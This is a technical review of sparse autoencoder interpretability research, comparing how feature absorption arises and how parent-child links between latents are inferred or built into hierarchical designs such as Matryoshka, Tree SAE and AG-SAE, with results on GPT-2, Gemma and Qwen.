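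A TopK SAE with tied weights and k = 2 would fire both latents. Its reconstruction would be 2f₁ + f₂, with a squared error of 1, so training would discourage this dictionary. An MP-SAE avoids the error by subtracting one latent's contribution before selecting the next, so it loses some of the protection against absorption that tied weights can give. The argument is weaker if the child's strength varies, because the absorbing latent then no longer fits every input exactly. *Tree SAE* doesn't test this explanation.

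GPT-2 may also not represent first letters with the geometry that the MP-SAE assumes. Chanin and colleagues' evidence for shared first-letter directions doesn't show that what distinguishes each word is perpendicular to them. GPT-2 Small may also represent spelling weakly, as *SAEBench* suggests small models in general might. But a weak representation alone wouldn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs did well on the same test and MP-SAEs did badly.

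### Absorption or family resemblance?

OrtSAE and C²R both treat similar decoder directions as a sign of a problem, but sibling features can have similar directions without absorption. Suppose "cat" and "dog" latents have each absorbed "pet", giving them the directions (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2, where pet, cat and dog are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. Two siblings that have absorbed nothing, but whose own directions overlap, could also have a similarity of 0.5, and OrtSAE would penalize both pairs equally.

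The penalty helps if the dictionary can represent the shared part with a separate latent. Otherwise, training can reduce the penalty only by moving the siblings' directions away from the ones the model uses. Low similarity after training therefore isn't evidence that the model represents these concepts with dissimilar directions.

Firing patterns don't easily distinguish a parent and child from two siblings either. After full absorption, the parent's and child's latents never fire together, but neither do the latents for mutually exclusive siblings. C²R's formula uses how strongly each latent fires over the batch, not whether two latents fire on the same inputs. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that the direct interaction between two latents depends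 on how often they fire together as well as on the angle between them. If siblings never fire together, their similarity does little harm to reconstruction, so there is less reason to make their directions less similar.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes a more selective penalty on latents whose directions a small second dictionary can rebuild from a few shared parts. This should detect a "red triangle" latent more reliably than comparing pairs of latents does. However, it could also penalize a real family of concepts, because the second dictionary can learn whatever direction its members share.

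## What makes one latent the parent of another

Matryoshka SAEs, OrtSAE and MP-SAEs change which latents a dictionary learns, but none records which latent is the parent of which, so researchers have to infer those links afterwards. They can't apply the definition of parent and child directly, because it describes features, and a latent doesn't always match its feature. It may fail to fire when the feature is present, or fire weakly when the feature is absent. Two latents can therefore violate the definition even if their features satisfy it, or satisfy it even if their features are unrelated.

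### Activation coverage

The most common criterion is *activation coverage*, the share of the child's firings on which the proposed parent also fires:

coverage(p, c) = (inputs on which p and c both fire) / (inputs on which c fires)

Latent p counts as a parent of latent c if the coverage, the fraction of c's tokens on which p also fires, is above a chosen threshold. If a "comma" latent fires on 1,000 tokens and a "punctuation" latent fires on 960 of them, the coverage is 0.96. If the "punctuation" latent fires on 10,000 tokens in all, the "comma" latent fires on only 9.6% of those. This low figure doesn't count against the link, since a general latent should often fire without any particular child.

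*CFM* (2026), which builds concept hierarchies for a vision model, weights each firing by the child's value:

weighted coverage(p, c) = (sum of c's values where p and c both fire) / (sum of c's values where c fires)

If the child fires on three inputs with values of 10, 10 and 1, and the parent fires on only the first two, plain coverage is 0.67 and weighted coverage is 0.95. *CFM* draws a link at 0.75 or above, the lowest threshold at which inspection showed no spurious children. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use the same formula with a threshold of 0.9 and ignore latents that fire on fewer than 20 of their 500,000 images, because coverage is unreliable for such rare latents.

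### Masked cosine similarity

Plain coverage ignores how strongly the latents fire. *Masked cosine similarity*, which Bricken and colleagues introduced, compares their values:

similarity(p, c) = Σ p(x)c(x) / (√Σ p(x)² × √Σ c(x)²)

Here p(x) and c(x) are the two latents' values on input x, and the sums include only inputs on which one chosen latent fires. Bricken and colleagues computed the similarity twice, choosing each latent in turn, and kept the larger result. Swapping the two latents doesn't change this score, so it can't show which one is the parent.

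Bussmann and colleagues kept only the version for the child's firings. They multiplied it by the ratio of the child's largest value to the parent's, hoping to give less weight to latents that barely fire, and used a threshold of 0.6.

*Tree SAE* compares four versions of the measure, with and without this scaling, and with either the latents' actual values or 1 for firing and 0 for not firing. The unscaled version with ones and zeros produced the most coherent pairs, and the scaled version with actual values produced the fewest. The best version ranks candidate pairs in the same order as activation coverage. If c fires on N inputs and p fires on M of them, the numerator is M and the two square roots are √M and √N, so the similarity is √(M/N), the square root of the coverage.

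### Decoder similarity

Another option is to compare what the latents add to the reconstruction. If their decoder directions d_p and d_c have length one, the decoder similarity is

similarity(p, c) = d_p · d_c

This measure has no direction either, so researchers need another reason to call one latent the parent. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train several dictionaries together and assign each latent in a wider dictionary to the most similar latent in the next narrower one. Encoder similarity, decoder similarity and joint firing gave comparable results. But their training method also adjusts the latents to fit the links, so these results don't show that the three measures agree in an ordinary dictionary.

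Absorption also raises decoder similarity, which is why OrtSAE penalizes similar decoder directions. If the parent and child features are perpendicular, a minimum threshold on decoder similarity would include a pair of latents distorted by absorption and exclude a pair that represents the features correctly.

In two GPT-2 Small dictionaries, *Tree SAE* found average decoder similarities of 0.044 and 0.060 among pairs with full activation coverage. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's activation space have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03. Some of the pairs are probably spurious, but decoder similarity still seems likely to miss many of the links that coverage finds.

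### Full coverage without a shared meaning

Activation coverage has the opposite problem of accepting unrelated pairs. *Tree SAE* found that latent 3098 in one dictionary fired on about 20% of test tokens. Its decoder direction was close to the direction along which the model's activations vary most, and the tokens it fired on had no recognizable theme. Yet the latent fully covered most of the dictionary's interpretable latents.

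A latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of another latent's firings. Latent 3098's full coverage therefore shows that it doesn't fire at random, but not that it represents a concept. Grandien and colleagues remove any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, which is about 300 children in their SAEs. This removes many meaningless parents but could also remove a latent that represents a general concept.

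Less frequent latents can cause the same problem. In another dictionary, latent 1343 fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. It fully covers latent 7487, which represents "Monday", and latent 15275, which fires on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires only weakly on the political words, but coverage counts any activation above zero.

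Both examples come from dictionaries in which some latents can fire only when an assigned parent fires, and this rule alone can produce full coverage. But *Tree SAE* also reports an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no such rule.

A higher firing threshold for the parent would exclude the political words. It would also exclude true children whose parent is partially absorbed, since the parent's latent fires weakly on those inputs too. Grandien and colleagues propose a related measure, *activation dominance*:

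dominance(p, c) = share of inputs with both latents firing on which p(x) ≥ c(x)

The time latent would probably score badly on the political words. But Grandien and colleagues expect dominance only on average, because a model can be more certain of a specific concept than of a general one. For example, it may recognize an egg without being sure it came from a chicken. The values of two latents may also not be comparable. For instance, the "short" latent fires far more strongly than the "starts with S" latent on other words.

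### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* adds a second requirement to coverage, which is that both latents should help to reconstruct the child's concept:

reconstruction score(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

The vector d* is the child concept's direction, taken from a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child's latent fires from all other tokens. Taking the smaller of the two values means that a strong match for the child can't make up for a poor match for the parent.

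The condition depends on the choice of counterexamples. A probe that separates "Monday" from all other tokens can use what "Monday" shares with other time words. If the counterexamples were all time words, that shared part wouldn't help, and the time latent would score lower. Probes trained against all other tokens tend to pick up broader concepts, which is usually a weakness but here helps identify the parent.

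It might seem simpler to use the child's encoder direction, which already determines when the child's latent fires. However, *Tree SAE* shows that in a simplified model with one parent and one child, training makes the child's encoder direction nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction. If k is the small overlap d_p · d_c, the child's encoder direction is approximately d_c − k d_p, so

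(d_c − k d_p) · d_p = k − k = 0

The encoder subtracts the overlap so that the two latents don't both reconstruct the same thing. A true parent would therefore score about zero, just like an unrelated latent.

The condition gave sensible results in the difficult cases. The time latent closely matched the probe for "Monday" but not the one for political words. The dense latent matched the probes for its ten best-covered children so poorly that it ranked only within the top 20,000 of the dictionary's roughly 24,600 latents.

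But the reconstruction condition isn't enough without coverage. Latent 4002, which represents numerical prefixes and fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did, probably because of the shared spelling. It would be the better parent under the reconstruction condition alone.

For large-scale tests, *Tree SAE* checks whether the parent's and child's decoder directions are both among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe. The child takes one of those five places, so a latent can have at most four parents under this test. Near-copies of the child could fill the other four and exclude a true parent.

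### When absorption hides the link

Absorption causes coverage to fail on true parents and children. In the "short" example from Chanin and colleagues, suppose that latent 1085 ("short") fires on 1,000 tokens. Latent 6510 ("starts with S") fires on none of them, so

coverage(6510, 1085) = 0 / 1,000 = 0

A dense, meaningless latent that fires on all 1,000 tokens has a coverage of 1, so using coverage to identify parents means accepting this latent and rejecting the true parent.

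Masked cosine similarity fails in the same way. The parent's value is zero wherever the child fires, so every product in the numerator is zero. Computing the similarity over the parent's firings instead doesn't help, because the child doesn't fire on those.

Decoder similarity weakly reflects the link. If the two latents share only the first-letter direction, their similarities with the probe (0.12 and about 0.6) imply a decoder similarity of about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07. This is higher than expected by chance, but a latent for a synonym such as "brief" could easily be more similar.

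The reconstruction condition might work better, because it doesn't require the parent's latent to fire. A probe for "short" could include some of the first-letter direction, which latent 6510's decoder direction matches. But *Tree SAE* also requires coverage, so this pair would still fail. Because a pair must meet both conditions, adding the reconstruction condition can remove false links but can't restore true ones that fail coverage.

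Partial absorption gives less consistent results across criteria. In the earlier toy example, the parent's latent fired weakly on two of the three inputs that contained the child, and not at all on the third. The coverage is 0.67, which is too low for a link at a threshold of 0.75. The masked cosine similarity, without scaling, is 0.79, which is well above the threshold of 0.6 and so gives a link.

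This also biases any study of absorption that uses links chosen by coverage. The worst cases of absorption never become links, so the remaining pairs understate how much absorption the dictionary has. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold guarantees that parents fire with their children at a high rate.

One workaround is to look for the parent in a narrower dictionary, where its latent may still be intact. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries of different widths in their TinyStories model. In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the female-words latent can't cover the "Lily" latent, but the female-words latent from the 300-latent dictionary can. However, this links latents from two different dictionaries, and narrow dictionaries are prone to hedging. Bussmann and colleagues present their trees as a way to explore possible cases of absorption, not as a full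 map of the model's concepts.

### Relations with the same firing pattern

Even without absorption, we can't tell from firing patterns how two concepts are related. The table gives the coverage we would expect for several kinds of pairs.

| Relation | First latent | Second latent | First covers second | Second covers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of | punctuation | comma | high | low |
| Part or aspect | tennis | tennis racket | high | low |
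| Co-occurrence | open sky | moon | high | low |
| Two levels apart | animal | owl | high | low |
| Redundant copy | "Monday" | "Monday" | high | high |

A child concept can be a kind of its parent, as a comma is a kind of punctuation mark, or only related to it, as a racket is to tennis. The difference matters if someone uses the hierarchy to draw conclusions, because whatever is true of all punctuation marks is true of commas, but little that is true of tennis is true of rackets. Grandien and colleagues deliberately accept both relations, as long as the child is more specific than the parent and usually implies it. In one of their learned hierarchies, the children of "chicken" include roosters, hens and eggs.

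Latents that merely occur together are harder to justify as parent and child. Grandien and colleagues found a latent for birds against an open sky whose children included latents for images of the moon and of plants. The reconstruction condition may not remove such pairs. If pictures of the moon nearly always include sky, a probe for the moon can use the sky direction too, and the "sky" latent will then match the probe.

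Redundant copies are easier to find, because each covers the other. Luo and colleagues measure coverage in both directions for a similar reason. They use one direction to check that children stay within their parent's scope, and the other to see how much of the parent's activity each child accounts for. However, high coverage in both directions doesn't prove that two latents are copies. If nearly all the punctuation in a dataset were commas, the "punctuation" and "comma" latents would look like copies. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, therefore also require the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.

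An ancestor two levels up also has high coverage, since the "animal" latent should fire on every owl. Grandien and colleagues therefore use *transitive reduction*, which deletes a direct link whenever a longer path connects the same two latents. If "animal" links to "bird" and "bird" links to "owl", it deletes the direct link from "animal" to "owl".

Absorption can interfere with this step as well. If the "owl" latent has absorbed "bird", the "bird" latent no longer covers it, so the two aren't linked. There is then no indirect path from "animal" to "owl", and the direct link stays. The resulting hierarchy looks tidy, but it places "owl" directly under "animal" instead of under "bird".

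A language model can judge whether a pair is related in meaning. Luo and colleagues showed a model the inputs on which each latent fired most strongly and asked whether the two sets had a valid hierarchical relationship. This should reject "time" and "Republican". It could even accept "starts with S" and "short", since the strongest examples don't reveal that the first latent fails to fire where the second does. But a dictionary with 24,576 latents has about 600 million ordered pairs, so researchers need a criterion that takes less compute to choose which pairs the model judges. If they use coverage, it will exclude the absorbed pairs.

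### Several parents at once

In a tree, each child has only one parent, so "short" can't be under both "starts with S" and "five-letter word". Bussmann and colleagues found that some latents had several parents above their threshold, and kept only the most similar parent to make the diagrams easier to read.

In some cases, only the parents together define the child's scope. Shen and colleagues describe a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that fires on references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal in court. Its three parents represent appellate language, forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and the parties to a lawsuit. The child fires on at most 38% of the tokens that activate any single parent, but on 442 of the 448 tokens that activate all three.

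For a set of parents, coverage is the share of the child's firings on which every parent fires. Here it is 442 out of 484, or 91%. This is stricter than checking each parent separately. If three parents each miss a different 3% of the child's firings, each has 97% coverage, but their joint coverage is only 91%. An absorbed parent would reduce joint coverage to zero, even if the other two were intact.

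The three parents together also predict the child's contribution to the reconstruction much better than the best single parent does, with a score of 0.55 compared with 0.25. This supports the idea that the child has several parents, but feature composition would give a similar result, since "blue" and "square" latents would together predict the contribution of a "blue square" latent. Shen and colleagues found that the "appellant" latent improves the reconstruction slightly beyond its parents, by about 6% of the error that remains when none of these latents is used. The latent is therefore more than a simple combination of the three, but this doesn't establish that the language model represents "appellant" as a separate feature.

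## Dictionaries that store parent–child links

Some SAEs learn the links between latents during training, so researchers don't have to infer them from a finished dictionary. Four such designs differ mainly in how freely they can link latents. The strictest permanently assigns each child to one parent, while the most flexible allows a latent to have zero to three parents, which can change during training. Two of the designs, H-SAE and HSAE, are easier to tell apart by author.

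### A small dictionary for each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts with a TopK SAE and gives each latent its own small dictionary. If a top-level latent represents "dog", the sub-latents in its dictionary might represent breeds. Each small dictionary runs only when its top-level latent fires, so a "corgi" sub-latent can't fire unless "dog" does.

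The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues described, in which a child's vector is its parent's vector plus something specific to the child. It processes an activation x in four steps:

1. Compute the values of the top-level latents and keep the k largest.
2. For each latent that remains, map x into a small space with four or eight dimensions.
3. Compute the values of that latent's 16 or 64 sub-latents in this space, and keep only the largest.
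4. Map the result back to the full space and add it to what the top-level latent contributes.

The reconstruction is therefore

x̂ = sum over firing latents j of [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ]

Here zⱼ and dⱼ are the top-level latent's value and decoder direction, Vⱼ maps x into the small space, SAEⱼ is the small dictionary, and Uⱼ maps its output back. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂_top‖² + two small penalties

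where x̂_top is the reconstruction from the top-level latents alone. Without the second term, a top-level latent could just switch its small dictionary on and off without representing anything itself. One penalty discourages top-level latents from responding to each other's decoder directions, and the other is an L1 penalty. Muchane and colleagues hoped that these would make the latents easier to combine, but they aren't sure that they do. The first penalty did keep latents from dying.

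Training changes what a parent and its sub-latents represent, but not the links between them. A concept with two parents therefore needs two copies, such as one "short" under "starts with S" and another under "five-letter word".

Allowing only one sub-latent to fire at a time suits children that exclude each other, such as dog breeds, but works less well when several children can apply at once. For example, one "airport" latent had sub-latents for US airports, the word "airport" and airport size. A sentence about a large American airport could match all three, but only one could fire.

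The small dictionaries add little computation because most of them don't run on a given input. With about 16,000 top-level latents and k = 32, the top-level encoder needs nearly 40 million multiplications per activation in Gemma 2 2B. The active small dictionaries need about 0.6 million, even though the SAE has more than 250,000 sub-latents.

Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, recorded as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE, and one version matched an ordinary SAE that took four times as much computation. But the two designs differed in sparsity. Each of the 32 active top-level latents can add a sub-latent, so up to 64 latents contribute to a reconstruction, compared with 32 in the ordinary SAE.

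First-letter absorption was lower than in the ordinary SAE and rose more slowly with width. A parent can't be absorbed by its own sub-latents, because a sub-latent can fire only when its parent does. But another top-level latent, such as one for "short", can still absorb the parent.

The top-level latents also depended less on language. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight, versus 3.1 for the ordinary SAE. One latent for marriage also fired on "svadba" and "Shaadi", the Serbian and Hindi words for a wedding. Its sub-latents included one for divorce and one for engagement.

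The evidence that the links themselves are meaningful is mainly examples like this one. Some of these links are associations, such as "Stanford" under "Bay Area". Muchane and colleagues also found latents that were hard to interpret, and the reconstructions were still far from perfect. They don't know whether a better design could fix this or it is a limit of dictionary learning.

### Adding a third level

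The hierarchy could go deeper if each sub-latent also had a small dictionary. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) describe this extension in *Digging Deeper* but test only two levels of latents. They apply the two-level version to concept embedding models, which are networks that predict labeled concepts and then use them for a task. Their version lets several sub-latents fire under one parent and is trained only on reconstruction error.

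Hill and colleagues used the SAE to discover finer concepts than the labels covered. In a synthetic dataset about kitchens, these were ingredients, such as apples, and varieties of them, such as red apples. They then trained a new network to predict the discovered concepts. Its average score was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages leave out any discovered concept that didn't match a known one with a score above 0.7. Still, most varieties had a match in every run, so varieties were not much harder to find than ingredients.

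### Separate dictionaries with links between them

Luo and colleagues train four JumpReLU SAEs together, with widths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation on its own. A latent can have at most one parent, from the next narrower dictionary. The 20% of latents with the weakest match to their best candidate parent have no parent, so the result is a partial forest.

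The children here together replace the parent, rather than adding detail to what it contributes as in Muchane and colleagues' design. A "weekday" latent in a narrow dictionary and a "Monday" latent in a wide one never contribute to the same reconstruction, so the "Monday" latent has to include whatever the "weekday" latent contributes. This would look like absorption in a single dictionary, but here the "weekday" latent can still fire on every Monday.

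The loss has two parts:

- For each dictionary, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for every latent that fires.
- For each parent, 0.01 × ‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖².

Suppose that "weekday" contributes w and "Monday" contributes w + 0.5m, where w and m are perpendicular vectors of length one. If both fire, their contributions differ by 0.5m, which adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the loss. If "Monday" fires without "weekday", the difference is w + 0.5m, which adds 0.0125. The second part therefore encourages a parent to fire with its children but doesn't force it to.

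When training computes a dictionary's reconstruction error, each parent's contribution also has a 5% chance of being replaced by the sum of its children's contributions. Every 5,000 steps, training reassigns each latent to the candidate parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own.

To test the links, Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did, and counted the mismatches. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the count was 21.3, compared with 36.1 when they trained the four SAEs independently and linked them afterwards. Leaving out the parent–child loss raised it to 29.7, while leaving out the random swaps raised it by only 0.9. The count also rose when they fixed the links early in training (24.2), gave every latent a parent (24.0), or allowed each parent only two children (22.8).

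The table shows activation coverage, averaged over linked pairs.

| Activations | Trained together | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

Training the dictionaries together helped in every case, but parents were still inactive during about a quarter of their children's firings in Gemma and about two thirds in Qwen. Luo and colleagues don't know whether these failures come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical. They also note that four levels may not suit every concept.

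Many of the links look sensible. One latent for time has a child for daily timescales and another for longer ones. The daily latent has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day.

Joint training also halved absorption in the widest dictionary, from 0.156 to 0.078, and left reconstruction almost unchanged. It made little difference in the narrowest one, where absorption was already below 0.02. Luo and colleagues weren't trying to reduce absorption. It may have dropped because the loss ties each latent to one in a narrower dictionary, where general latents have fewer gaps.

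### Children that need an active parent

A Tree SAE puts parents and children in a single dictionary, which it divides into two or four layers. A latent can have one parent in any earlier layer, or no parent. If it has one, the parent acts as a gate:

- If the parent fires, the child has the value that the encoder gives it.
- If the parent is silent, the child's value is zero.

The rule applies at every level of the tree, so an inactive latent also keeps its grandchildren inactive. Each layer has its own limit on how many latents can be active. In one SAE with four layers and an L0 of 32, the limits were 21, 5, 4 and 2.

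If x̂ₗ is what layer l adds to the reconstruction, training minimizes

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂)‖² + … + a small term to revive dead latents

This is a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE. The gate guarantees full activation coverage. The nested loss is meant to satisfy the reconstruction condition, which requires that the parent also help reconstruct the child's concept.

*Tree SAE* supports this with an analysis of one concept, one parent and one child. Under the ordinary loss, the child can reconstruct the concept alone while the parent points in an unrelated direction. The nested loss discourages this because the parent's layer must also reconstruct the concept without the child. But the nested loss is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept so completely that the child adds nothing to the reconstruction. A parent with several children can't specialize in all of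 them, so this outcome may be less likely in practice, but the analysis doesn't cover that case.

Gating also means that a child rarely fires if its parent rarely fires, so the child has little to learn from and may die. During training, the method moves dead latents to parents that fire on many inputs or on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It measures a parent's *capacity* as the total loss on inputs where the parent fires, and tries to make the smallest capacity per child as large as possible. With four children to place and two parents whose capacities are 12 and 5, the first parent gets three children and the second gets one. Halfway through training, the method detaches any latents that are still dead from their parents, so they can fire whether or not those parents do.

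This procedure first assigns a parent to a dead latent, which then learns something useful that occurs when the parent fires. The procedure never compares their meanings, so whether the two end up related depends on the gate and the loss.

*Tree SAE* reports results for SAEs with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80 on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and they reconstructed activations better. They had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs when both had about 6,000 latents, and similar amounts at about 49,000. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they don't seem to be copies of one another.

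The Tree SAE had a larger share of parent–child pairs that met the reconstruction condition than TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs did. However, links inferred from its firing patterns did almost as well as its stored links. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the dictionary its training produces, and less from storing the links.

The main limitation that *Tree SAE* reports is a large number of dead latents. In one test, moving dead latents to new parents left almost none dead, while 8% of one layer stayed dead without this step. But that test applied the revival term to every layer, whereas the main SAEs applied it only to the first, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. *Tree SAE* suggests that a softer gate might help. It also reports that some stored pairs still violate the reconstruction condition.

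### No parent, one parent or several

Shen and colleagues designed the adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) for concepts that don't fit in a tree. It uses four separate dictionaries with the same widths as Luo and colleagues', but a latent's parents can come from any of them. The links don't act as gates. After training, each dictionary works like an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and the graph is a separate record.

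AG-SAE judges a set of parents as a whole. A set P becomes a candidate for child c only if it passes four tests:

- **Coverage.** All the parents fire together on at least 40% of the child's firings.
- **Support.** The parents' contributions add up to something close to the child's.
- **Comparison.** The support score beats that of every smaller set within P, and of every other set of the same size from a shortlist, by at least 0.001.
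- **Contribution.** Adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction at least slightly, which rules out copies.

The support score is

support(c, P) = 1 − (average of ‖child's contribution − sum of parents' contributions‖²) / (average of ‖child's contribution‖²)

The averages cover the inputs on which the child fires. A score of 1 means the parents match the child exactly, and 0 means they do no better than having no parents.

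Scoring parents in sets exposes redundancy that individual scores would miss. Suppose the child contributes a + b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. One latent contributes a, a second contributes b, and a third is a copy of the first. Each latent alone has a support score of 0.5, so the individual scores don't distinguish the copy from the latent for b. As a set, the latents for a and b score 1, while the latent for a and its copy score 0.

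The method then accepts the sets with the highest support first and skips any that would create a loop. A latent can have at most three parents.

### The appellant example

The "appellant" latent described earlier has three parents. Shen and colleagues tested how much each one helps to predict what the latent contributes on new text.

| Parents | Fit |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.55 |
| Without appellate language | 0.45 |
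| Without "appeal" and "appellant" | 0.44 |
| Without the parties to a lawsuit | 0.35 |
| Only "appeal" and "appellant" | 0.25 |

The last row shows the best single parent, so a tree, which allows each child only one parent, would lose more than half of the fit. Every parent improves the fit, even though the one for "appeal" and "appellant" might seem to make the others unnecessary. The best alternative set of three parents that Shen and colleagues tested scored 0.46. They chose this example because its legal vocabulary is easy to read, so other latents with several parents may be less clear.

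### Training with the graph

AG-SAE alternates between choosing links and improving the dictionaries. A loss term rewards dictionaries in which the chosen links pass the tests more easily. If the reconstruction keeps missing the same direction when a child and its parents all fire, the method adds a latent for that direction or reuses an existing one.

Another step, *absorption realignment*, is meant to return the parent's direction to the parent. It splits a child's decoder direction into amounts δ of its parents' directions and a remainder r that is specific to the child. For one parent, the combined contribution of child and parent can then be written in two ways:

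z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c r + (z_p + δz_c) d_p

Suppose "short" has fully absorbed "starts with S". As in the earlier toy example, the child's latent has the value √2 and the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and the parent's latent has the value 0. Then δ is 1/√2, and the parent's new value is 0 + √2 × 1/√2 = 1. The child is left with only f₂, as in the dictionary researchers want. AG-SAE writes the child's direction in the split form during training, so that errors in the shared part also adjust the parent's direction. It doesn't overwrite the latents' values this way.

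Shen and colleagues applied realignment once to a finished SAE. The absorption fraction fell from 42% to 28% and full absorption from 39% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. They report that realignment resolved 71% of 15,306 known cases of absorption, but the overall rates fell by only about a third, so either new cases appeared or the two counts cover different tokens.

Realignment requires identifying the parent first, and the coverage test rejects a parent that never fires with the child. The method therefore works only if the parent still fires on some of the child's inputs, or if another dictionary contains an intact version of it.

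AG-SAE chooses every parent set again after each round. It stops when few sets change and the latents' contributions are stable. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 3% of the sets changed in the last round. Of the 30,720 latents, 65% had no links, 12% had children but no parents, 18% had one parent and 5% had several parents. The longest chain had nine latents, more than the four levels that Luo and colleagues' design allows. About 28% of the links ran from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, so width is only a rough guide to how general a latent is.

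The proportions were similar when Shen and colleagues used biomedical text. In a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, a third of the latents with parents had more than one.

### Effects on the model's output

Shen and colleagues also tested whether AG-SAE's latents have more influence on the model than those of an ordinary SAE. For each letter, they found the latent that best predicts whether a word starts with it. They then removed that latent's contribution from words that start with the letter, or added it to words that don't.

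Removing the latent lowered the model's score for the letter, relative to the other letters, by 3.9 points on average, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary SAE. Adding it raised the score by 4.8 points, compared with 4.2. Both effects were larger than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 26 letters. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

The chosen latents fired equally often in both SAEs, so fewer gaps can't explain this result. More training doesn't explain it either, because when Shen and colleagues continued training from the same starting point, the effects grew with AG-SAE's method but not with ordinary training. They didn't run the test on the other hierarchical designs, so it isn't clear whether the stronger effects depend on allowing several parents.

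### Comparing the designs on known features

Shen and colleagues compared AG-SAE with the Tree SAE, Matryoshka SAEs, and Luo and colleagues' design, but not with Muchane and colleagues'. The comparison isn't independent, because Shen and colleagues trained their own versions of the competing designs and wrote the tests.

The first test used artificial data with 24 features. Eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The table also includes 32 false links that a method should reject, such as links to a grandparent or to a feature that is only correlated with the child.

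| Design | Features found (of 24) | Correct parent sets (of 24) | False links rejected (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Luo and colleagues | 23 | 10 | 25 |
| *Tree SAE* | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Ordinary SAE | 24 | 8 | not applicable |

An ordinary SAE gets eight parent sets right because it has no links and eight features have no parents. The Tree SAE did no better. Designs that allow one parent per feature could have got 16 sets right, but each found the parent for only two of the eight features that have exactly one. The Tree SAE's main problem was probably its dictionary, which learned fewer than half of the features.

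The data suited AG-SAE in two ways. An ordinary SAE already recovered every feature, so AG-SAE only had to link accurate latents. Related features also had correlated directions, which the support score detects.

### Comparing the designs on Gemma

The second test used layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and samples of links from each design. A link had to pass three checks:

- **Prediction.** The parents predict the child's contribution on new data better than subsets or alternative parents do.
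- **Added value.** The child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.
- **Meaning.** A language model judges the child to be a more specific version of its parent, or to fall within the combined meaning of several parents.

The three middle columns of the table cover links to a single parent. The last column covers all the links sampled.

| Design | Absorption | Prediction | Added value | Meaning | All three checks |
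|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 9.2% | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | 10.2% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary SAEs, linked afterwards | 51.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, linked afterwards as a tree | 12.7% | 48.3% | 54.5% | 24.3% | 22.4% |
| *Tree SAE* | 5.1% | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

The last column understates AG-SAE's lead because half of AG-SAE's sample consists of links to two or three parents, which are harder to get right. On single-parent links alone, its rate works out to 74%.

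The first two checks favor AG-SAE, however, because they resemble the tests it uses to choose its links. Near-perfect scores mean that the links hold up on new data, but they don't show that those tests are the right criteria for choosing links.

The prediction check is also biased against designs that keep parent and child in one dictionary. In these designs, the child should add only what its parent lacks, so their directions should be nearly perpendicular and the parent can't predict much of the child's contribution. The average decoder similarity between parent and child in a Tree SAE was 0.044. If the two latents' values rise and fall together, a parent with that similarity can explain at most 0.044², or about 0.2%, of the child's contribution. To pass, the parent must beat every alternative by 0.1 percentage points, so even a correct parent could easily fail.

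The check on meaning is the fairest of the three, because AG-SAE doesn't use the language model's judgments to choose links. AG-SAE still did best. Ordinary SAEs with links added after training came second, ahead of Luo and colleagues' design, so building links into training doesn't guarantee more meaningful links.

This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, who found that a language model accepted more of their links than links added afterwards. But both methods in their comparison had to find parents for most latents. Shen and colleagues linked two latents in the ordinary SAEs only if their firing patterns were similar enough, which excluded weak candidates.

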